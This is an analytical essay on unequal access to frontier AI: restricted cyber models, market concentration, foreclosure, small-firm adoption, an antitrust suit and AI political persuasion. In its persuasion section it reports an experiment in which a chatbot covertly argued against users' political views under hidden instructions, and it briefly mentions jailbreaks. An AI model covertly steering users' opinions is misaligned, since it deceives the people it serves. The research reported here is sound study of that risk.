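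Access to Mythos has since widened. On 21 August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws, and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that the tool was in public beta for Claude Enterprise customers. Since 6 October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access at which Anthropic's models block fewer of their requests. Glasswing members move into one of these levels. Applicants no longer need an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

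### Why defenders might need a head start

Old software contains many flaws that nobody has noticed. If a model that can find them is released to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start looking together, but attackers have less to do. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, and can use it the day they find it. Defenders have to find as many flaws as they can, check that each is real, write a fix and get people to install it. Giving defenders the model first lets them do some of this work before attackers have it.

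Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. It combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported all of these flaws, and the software's maintainers fixed them.

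Developers could instead release such a model to everyone with filters against misuse, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a request to find flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards good enough to release the full cyber capabilities of Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. When a company cannot reliably tell good requests from bad ones, choosing trustworthy users is a reasonable alternative.

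People without access can benefit too. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in widely used software, a small foreign bank gets the update. But nobody has used the model to check the software the bank wrote itself, or how it set up its network. The head start therefore protects outsiders best where they use the same software as the partners.

### Whether the head start worked

A head start closes a flaw in time if:

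time to find, check, fix and install < time until attackers have the same capability

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill 80 days after Glasswing began. But Sol has safeguards and runs on machines that OpenAI controls. A comparable open-weight model poses a bigger risk, because anyone can remove its safeguards. AISI judged in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, performs comparably to Mythos 5.

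By that measure, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of about seven months. The organisations that joined in June had five months, and security teams that first got access through the October application process had at most four weeks. The smaller defenders who waited longest had the least time to prepare, though they also benefited from fixes earlier partners had made to shared software.

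Glasswing partners found flaws quickly, reporting more than 10,000 serious or critical ones by 2 June. But a flaw remains a risk until someone fixes it, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws has become the bottleneck. CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At the time, that tool ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, so the figure shows that AI can speed up repairs, but not that exclusive access to Mythos did. CyberScoop also cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

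There is therefore strong evidence that the head start helps with finding flaws, but much weaker evidence that it helps with fixing them. A better test would be to count how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed by November and how many of their users had installed the fixes. Fixing even some of the flaws by then is useful, because someone with Kimi can no longer exploit those flaws on an updated machine.

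The bottleneck also matters to whether Anthropic should have let more defenders in sooner. If volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot keep up with the reports they already get, giving thousands more people Mythos could make things worse. That risk does not apply to a bank or hospital that wants to check its own code and has staff to fix it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, but Glasswing included only 200 organisations in June.

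### Who should choose

Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in cybersecurity, because access to their models now affects which security firms can offer the best service. Selective access also lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. Anthropic agrees that it should not run a selective access programme alone forever, and suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually take over.

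Political favouritism is a risk when the government chooses the users. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that officials could discriminate between companies if there were no published criteria or appeals. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made a similar complaint.

Before the June letter, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute does not prove the letter was retaliation, since Amazon and other companies had raised the alarm and Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. But because the government published no standard for such decisions, outsiders cannot check whether it would have treated another company the same way.

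People who depend on approval might also avoid criticising whoever grants it. The evidence for this is thin and concerns developers rather than users. One unnamed person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have threatened Anthropic's plans to sell shares. Yet Anthropic publicly criticised the export order the day it received it, and OpenAI criticised government approval in the post announcing its restricted release. A small security firm hoping for access to Mythos has less power than either company, and outsiders would probably never know if it kept quiet for fear of losing its chance.

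OpenAI wrote that government approval should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a clear and fair process based on technical facts. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. Developers would benefit from rules that make it harder to stop a release, but independent critics also want published criteria.

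### Allies and foreign users

Foreign users have the least say in who gets a model. They cannot vote for the officials who decide, and few of them work for organisations important enough to get early access. Even before the June restrictions, Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted that frontier AI would become scarce outside a small group of American companies, and gave three reasons that reinforce one another.

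Developers and governments limit access partly for security. Both want to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, and developers also want to stop foreign competitors from distilling their models. The shortage of computing power also limits access. Each new customer takes up scarce chips, so foreign countries have less bargaining power as customers than they had with ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Leicht argues that falling prices for older abilities do little for a company or a defender who needs the best model to keep up with a rival or an attacker.

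The third reason is American policy. Once the government controls access for security reasons, it could use that control in a trade dispute. Leicht also suggests that the NSA, which holds secret flaws, might want early access to learn which of them a new model can find, so that it can use those flaws before anyone fixes them. Leicht expects national security agencies to get new models first, then trusted defenders (mostly American), then vetted companies. Most other people would get limited products, and full access only once the next model was already on its way.

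Part of Leicht's forecast came true within weeks. American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones, and GPT-5.6 went first to customers whom the government had cleared. But both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on sale worldwide by 9 July, and Glasswing already had members in more than 15 countries. So far, foreign users have waited weeks for public models and longer for models with fewer safeguards. The lasting exclusion that Leicht forecast has not happened for public models, though the June letter showed that the US government is willing to cut off even close allies without warning.

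Restrictions may also push foreign users towards Chinese models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. The June restrictions alone reduced American companies' technical lead only slightly, since the delays of 13 or 19 days were short compared with Kimi K3's lag of about three months. The loss of trust could matter more, because a foreign hospital or bank that relies on an American model now has to plan for losing it overnight, whereas it could keep running a downloaded Kimi model on its own machines.

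## Competition between firms with and without the best models

A company that one AI developer turns away can go to another if the other sells a model that is about as good. The harm unequal access does to ordinary firms therefore depends partly on how many developers compete at the frontier.

### Why few companies may end up making the best models

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, set out the economic case for expecting few. Because a developer pays the cost of creating a model only once, its average cost falls as it sells more:

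average cost = development cost ÷ units sold + cost of running each unit

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $5 per million tokens to run. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $15 per million. One that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $6, and can undercut the smaller seller and still make a profit. Economists call this an economy of scale. There is also an economy of scope, because the same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so the developer spreads its costs over many industries. Both economies are weaker than in ordinary software, because every request to a model uses costly computing power.

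Korinek and Vipra's larger worry is that the market will tip, meaning that one or a few firms pull so far ahead that the others give up. Online platform markets often tipped after years of fierce, loss-making competition. The winners benefited from economies of scale, network effects (each user makes the service more valuable to the others), data from existing users and those users' reluctance to switch. Network effects matter much less for AI models, since a ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger joins. User data helps, but it is not the main source of better models. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if extra data soon stops adding much.

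AI favours the leader in a way particular to the technology, because a developer with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster. That developer may draw steadily further ahead unless progress gets harder at the same rate. Rising costs also favour the leader, because a market of a given size can pay for fewer developers as each new model gets more expensive. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra do not predict whether it will grow faster than costs.

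They also worry about vertical integration, where one company owns or controls several stages of production. A developer might join with a cloud company that supplies its chips, or sell applications that compete with its customers' products. Integration can lower prices, because a single company adds one profit margin where two separate companies would each add their own. But it also gives the company a reason to limit rivals' access to something they need.

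### What has happened since

OpenAI has not kept the market it led in 2023. That year, ChatGPT took 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30%. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra report, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in the share of business customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, that pay for its products. By October the figures were 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Businesses don't seem firmly tied to one supplier. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian found that 16% of them paid both companies, twice the share of a year earlier.

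Yet a market can become more concentrated even when its leader changes. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these figures. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. For these three sellers alone, the sum rose from 2,770 to 4,067. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

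New firms can enter the market for frontier models if they have very large funds. Korinek and Vipra noted that Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, and concluded that anyone willing to spend enough could join. The company, now called SpaceXAI, raised its share of Ramp's customers from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. But entry has since become more expensive, and a company that has to match Anthropic's spending on compute needs a backer on the scale of SpaceX.

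The average price of AI tokens has fallen recently, but the best models have become more expensive per token. Kharazian finds that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in one month, though part of that fall may come from customers moving to smaller models. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens generated by GPT-4o, its best general model. In November 2026 the rate for the top public models was about $40. Today's models do far more with the same number of tokens, so the price of a finished task may still have fallen. But a firm that needs the newest model to keep up with a rival pays more per token than it did two years ago.

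Open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for easier work. Menlo estimates that they account for 19% of usage, up from 11%, but only 4% of spending. They trail the best models by several months, so they put less pressure on the price of the hardest work.

No single developer has come to dominate the market. The leading developers' public models are still similar in capability, which is evidence against a runaway leader. However, a lead gained by using AI to build AI would appear first in a developer's internal models.

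### A model of two rival firms

Most firms buy AI to help produce other goods and services. A textbook model of competition shows when unequal access to AI hurts these firms, and when it also hurts their customers.

Two firms, A and B, sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs either firm 40 to make. A firm earns the most by producing half of what is left after subtracting its unit cost and its rival's output from 100. If both do this, each makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns (60 − 40) × 20 = 400.

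If AI then cuts A's unit cost to 25, A's output rises to 30 units and B's falls to 15. The table shows the results, excluding the cost of the AI. The customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, which in this model equals half the square of total output.

| Who has the AI | Price | A's profit | B's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
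| Only A | 55 | 900 | 225 | 1,012.5 |
| Both | 50 | 625 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Only A, and B has left | 62.5 | 1,406 | 0 | 703 |

When only firm A has the AI, firm B loses almost half its profit, but customers pay less than before. They would be even better off if B had it too. But if B closes, A charges 62.5, which is more than customers paid before either firm had AI.

Whether B closes depends on its fixed costs, such as rent and salaries, which do not vary with output and are not in this table. If they are 300 a year, B has gone from a profit of 100 to a loss of 75. If they are 200, it would survive. Even if B leaves, a new firm with the same AI could enter and earn 625 less its fixed costs, which would bring the price back to 50. Customers therefore suffer lasting harm only if A keeps the AI to itself or something else keeps new firms out.

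### Earlier access

OpenAI gave GPT-4 to Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley before its general release in 2023. Korinek and Vipra say this gave the three companies an advantage over their competitors, and that such advantages could matter more as models spread through the economy. Selected partners in Glasswing have since had a longer head start with a stronger model.

A short delay does limited damage in the two-firm model. If the profits are annual and B gets the AI nine weeks after A, B earns about 556 over the year and A about 673. A gains more, but B still earns well above the 400 it made before. If B never gets the AI, it earns 225 a year.

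Real firms need time to learn to use a model, and customers who leave during those nine weeks may not come back. A firm with little cash may also close before it gets access. The head start is probably most valuable where the model is most of the product, as with a security company whose customers want it to find flaws before anyone else does, while a language school or a bakery can usually wait.

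### Larger budgets

Most firms can buy the same public models, but they spend very different amounts on AI. In October, by Kharazian's figures, the median firm among Ramp's customers spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200, about 625 times as much. The ratio was roughly the same in July, when TechInformed reported $12 and $7,401.

These figures compare firms across different industries, not direct competitors. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A software start-up that spends $10,000 per engineer may take customers from a software start-up with less money, but not from a plumber who spends $16. Nobody has published the spending gap between direct competitors, which is the gap that matters for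 competition.

High spending on AI does not necessarily bring high returns. A firm might use ten times as many tokens because it has found ten times as much useful work, or because nobody is monitoring its spending.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

Foreclosure means that a supplier refuses to supply firms that compete with it or its partners, or gives them worse access. The best-known AI case involves Windsurf, a coding tool that ran on several developers' models. In June 2025, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

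Windsurf could still offer Google's models, and its users could connect to Claude through their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, another coding company called Cognition bought what was left, and Claude became available in Windsurf again. The cut was temporary, but it came when Windsurf's customers could easily switch to a rival tool, including Anthropic's own Claude Code.

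Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service by using Claude Code, Wired reported. Those terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

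OpenAI's business terms have long contained a similar ban on using its models' output to develop rival models. Such terms have a fair purpose, since a competitor could otherwise distil an expensive model for a fraction of its development cost. But as developers move into their customers' markets, more and more products count as "competing". A start-up that had built a coding assistant on Claude, for example, became a competitor as well as a customer when Anthropic launched Claude Code.

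The two-firm model shows when an AI developer gains by refusing to supply a competitor. Firm A develops the AI, sells its own product in competition with firm B, and can offer B the AI for a flat fee. With no fixed costs, the AI raises B's profit from 225 to 625, so B would pay up to 400 for it. A would then make up to 625 + 400 = 1,025, against 900 if it refused, so A should sell. If each firm instead has fixed costs of 300, B closes without the AI, and A makes 1,106 as the only seller. With the AI, B stays open and each firm makes 325 before the fee. A can then make at most 650, so it earns more by refusing.

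A second developer with an equally good model would defeat this plan, because B could buy from that developer instead. The number of developers at the frontier therefore matters a great deal to the firms that buy from them, and a model that only one developer has is a greater danger to these firms than a high price.

A developer can also squeeze a rival's margins while still supplying it. As Parekh's comparison showed, a subscription can buy far more tokens than the same money does at list prices. An independent coding company that pays list price cannot match that for a customer who uses the full allowance. The squeeze is smaller in practice because most subscribers use much less and large buyers may negotiate discounts, but it still falls on the independent company and not on the developer.

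Sales figures are consistent with either foreclosure or ordinary commercial success. Menlo reports that sales of the AI developers' own coding products grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, which raised their share of the market from roughly a quarter to about 70%. Independent companies are not dying out, since sales of all other coding products grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion. But the totals can't show how much of the developers' gain in share came from better products and how much from cheaper access to the underlying models.

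Some independent companies sell themselves to a developer. DevOps.com reported that SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company, bought the coding tool Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026. Cursor had let its users choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its new owner has a reason to steer those users towards Grok, SpaceXAI's model. Anthropic and OpenAI now have the same reason to limit the tool's access to their models that Anthropic had with Windsurf. But SpaceXAI also gains a product to challenge two larger rivals with, which could benefit customers.

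### AI use by firm size

Large firms use AI more than small ones in every major survey. The newest US figures come from the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages them over the six rounds up to 22 October 2026. The latest annual figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are for 2025.

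| Survey | Small firms using AI | Firms with 250 or more staff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, October 2026, from Willison | 23.8% (20–49 staff) | 40.7% | 1.7 |
| Eurostat, 2025 | about 17% (10–49 staff) | about 55% | 3.2 |
| OECD, 2025 | about 17% (10–49 staff) | about 52% | 3.1 |

The rows are based on different survey questions and dates, so the lower American ratio does not prove that small American firms are better off. In the EU, about 11% of small firms and 41% of large firms used AI in 2024. Both shares have since risen. The small firms' share grew faster in proportion, but the gap still widened from 30 percentage points to 38.

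PrincetonInfo's *Census Bureau* reports, from Census data, that AI use grew among American businesses with at least 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026 but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In mid-June, 19.8% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 38.5% of those with at least 250. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census figures with an Atlanta Fed survey that found less difference among the smaller size groups, especially in the use of language models.

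The share of firms counted as AI users depends heavily on the question asked. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives three estimates. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. About 56% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which uses a nationally representative sample, put the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December and May.

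*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. It estimates that 18% of firms have adopted AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large employers are more likely to have adopted it. None of these surveys shows which firms have the best models, since a firm where one person asks a free chatbot for a slogan can count the same as one that runs Fable 5.2 all night.

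### Access or ability

Small firms may lag for reasons that have little to do with access. A good public model costs $20 a month, which almost any business can afford. But small firms often lack someone with time to work out how to use it, or records that a model can use. The cost of fitting AI to a business is also largely fixed. Suppose setup costs 100 and AI then saves 15 on each unit produced. A firm that makes 30 units saves 450 and comes out ahead, while one that makes 5 saves 75 and loses money, although both can buy the same model at the same price.

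The Census figures show no significant rise in AI use over five months among businesses with fewer than 20 employees. If price and access were the main obstacles, use by these firms should have climbed as models got cheaper. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses Ramp's data, shows that small firms trail medium and large ones, but that industry makes a much bigger difference than size. Software and publishing firms lead, and hotels and restaurants come last. This suggests firms adopt AI largely according to how much of their work it can do. Ramp's data leave out free tools and AI built into other software, both of which small firms may rely on.

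JPMorganChase's *Small Business in the Age of AI* says that lower costs and easier access have spread AI among small firms, but warns that wider access may not be enough without help with skills and capacity. Only about 15% of Chase's small-business card customers paid for AI in July, mostly in small monthly amounts (Chase, 2026). *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* reports that nearly 40% of small firms in a 2024 survey used AI or planned to, and that many firms interested in AI faced other barriers, such as policy and regulation (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026).

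An experiment in Kenya helps separate the effect of access to AI from that of the user's ability. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the other half an ordinary business guide. The adviser ran on GPT-4, then among the strongest models available. On average, it made no detectable difference to sales and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment improved by roughly 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse than similar owners without the adviser.

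Free access to a frontier model thus widened the gap between the stronger and weaker businesses. The weaker owners had the model but may have lacked the judgement to tell good advice from bad, or the money to carry it out. The businesses were very small. GPT-4 is also now old, and a current model that does the work itself might help owners who did not benefit from advice alone.

Research on employees gives more support to the hope that AI helps the weakest most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents at one company as it introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced agents gained the most. But a large company had chosen the tool, fitted it to the job and told everyone how to use it. The owner of a small shop has to make those decisions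 alone.

Cheap models let small firms produce things they could not otherwise afford, such as a first draft of a contract or a simple website. There is little evidence that small firms gain more from this than large ones do, and when token prices fall, the firms that buy the most tokens save the most money.

Larger effects on competition may not have arrived yet. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their own firm over the past three years, though on average executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. Firms that were already more productive used AI more, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would overstate AI's effect on productivity. Few real firms have seen a cut in unit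 cost close to the 37.5% that firm A gets from AI in the two-firm model.

The typical small business today seems to be limited more by its ability to use AI than by its access to the best models. Access matters more to the minority of firms whose product depends on having a model as good as their rivals', such as makers of coding tools, security companies and AI start-ups, and skill doesn't help them if nobody will sell them that model. No one has yet tested whether ability or access matters more by randomly giving similar small firms either a frontier model or a cheap one, with the same training, and comparing their sales a year later.

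### The agreement to "pace the frontier"

The danger discussed so far is that one developer gets too far ahead. In September 2026 the leading developers faced the opposite accusation, of agreeing not to race. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

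Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* names the agreement after the complaint's central phrase.

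The plaintiffs accept that each developer may slow down on its own and object only to developers deciding together to do so, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They trace the plan to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement saying that competition kept any one developer from slowing down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

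American law bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei recognised the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

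The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement and that it harmed them. Four executives can praise the same idea in public without having promised each other anything. There is also no visible slowdown in the models on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two months after the essay, and it scored above the earlier trend. However, Anthropic probably did most of the work on that model before September, and nobody can observe how good it would have been without the alleged deal.

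If frontier AI development slowed, open-weight models that stayed the same number of months behind would be closer in capability to the best models. But if all developers slowed only their releases, their internal models would pull further ahead of the models customers can use, and customers could no longer switch to a rival that had not slowed its releases.

Competition authorities have examined the AI industry mainly through its investments. Korinek and Vipra report that the American, British and EU authorities jointly warned in July 2024 about control of key inputs and about partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights such as a share of revenue and some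 say in decisions, and that the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder to switch clouds and could deprive other developers of computing power and engineers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and found that none qualified for a full merger investigation. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small developer, the authority did treat the hiring as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

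European authorities have gone further in a case about distribution. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots, while keeping its own, Meta AI, in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms that December. In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had probably broken EU competition rules, and said it intended to impose temporary measures. The case concerns access to customers, so it does not settle how the same authorities would treat a developer that withheld its best model from a rival. Such a rival would find it harder to force access in the United States, where the courts rarely require even a monopolist to supply its competitors.

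## Persuasion, lobbying and unequal political influence

Democracies promise citizens something like an equal chance in politics, though nobody promises firms an equal chance in the market. The American political theorist Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that equal votes are not enough, and that citizens also need an adequate and equal opportunity to put questions on the agenda and to argue for the outcome they want. Under this principle, called political equality, some people can win more often because they argue better or try harder, but influence should not depend on wealth or connections.

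No country fully meets this standard, and unequal access to AI may take democracies further from it. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, expects this, arguing that one person, one vote assumes citizens bring roughly equal mental capacity to a decision, and that this capacity now depends on which model a citizen can run. That account of equal voting is doubtful, because Dahl defended it on the ground that everyone's interests count equally, and voters have always differed in education. Unequal access is still a practical worry, though, because an equal vote is worth less when one side can buy much better advocacy.

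People with the money or insider status to get a better model could use it to gain political influence, by winning over voters or by shaping the laws and rules officials write. Even if everyone had the same model, its developer could still decide which positions it will argue for.

### Persuading voters

AI can already persuade people in text conversations more effectively than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for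 prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

In a separate test with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something else, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

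The AI models' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

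Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before an election or keep talking to them.

These experiments used models that anyone could pay for. They show how much AI helps a campaign that would otherwise use people, but not how much an exclusive model would help a campaign whose rivals have publicly available ones.

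A developer could also try to influence its users without telling them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters who used the researchers' own chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation that openly argued against their view. The covert campaign moved the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

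The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who did see it changed their views only slightly, perhaps because a passing sentence or two is much less persuasive than a whole conversation. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

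A determined developer could do more than this, because Velez and colleagues kept their instructions mild and did not retrain the models. But pushing harder would make the campaign easier to detect, and outsiders could check for it by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. The 21-point figure is also limited evidence, because the researchers paid people to have the conversation and took the measurement immediately afterwards.

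### How much the choice of model matters

Exclusive access to the newest model would help a campaign a great deal if that model persuaded much better than one anybody can run. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, suggests that size alone adds little. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models, and a model trained with ten times as much compute shifted opinion by about 1.6 points more. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the study estimates a hundredfold increase in compute would add.

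The same researchers made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older of those two versions of GPT-4o. At each turn the small model wrote 12 or more possible replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9. The small model can run on a laptop, but a poor campaign could not copy the method so easily, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. A developer or rich campaign that owns such records would keep an advantage over rivals even if they downloaded a better model.

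Newer studies also find large differences between models, and not only between old and new ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four leading models in November 2025. In conversations about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people who supported a $15 minimum by 16.7 points and Grok 4 by 10.7. Both were close to the frontier at the time, so the difference probably reflects how their developers trained them. The effect of instructions also varied by model. Across the study's two topics, GPT-5 shifted opinion by about 20 points when the researchers simply told it to persuade and by 11 when they told it to rely on facts, while Claude was slightly more persuasive when told to rely on them.

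Velez and colleagues made the most direct comparison between an open-weight model and a newer closed one, in a side experiment with 1,000 people. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted views on basic income by 0.82 standard deviations and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. Claude's effect was almost 50% larger, but the margins of error overlap and the researchers did not test the difference. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports another experiment, in which two small open-weight models ranked among the best persuaders. This is weak evidence because the "voter" they had to persuade was another AI model.

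A better model therefore probably gives a campaign some advantage, but skill in training and instructing a model can outweigh it. None of these experiments included an internal model, and a developer could have trained one to persuade much better than any model on sale.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour most, so the best model for changing opinions may not be the best for getting supporters to vote.

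### Why reach matters more

Even a clear advantage in each conversation has little effect on an election if few voters have the conversation:

change in the total vote = share of voters reached × change among those voters

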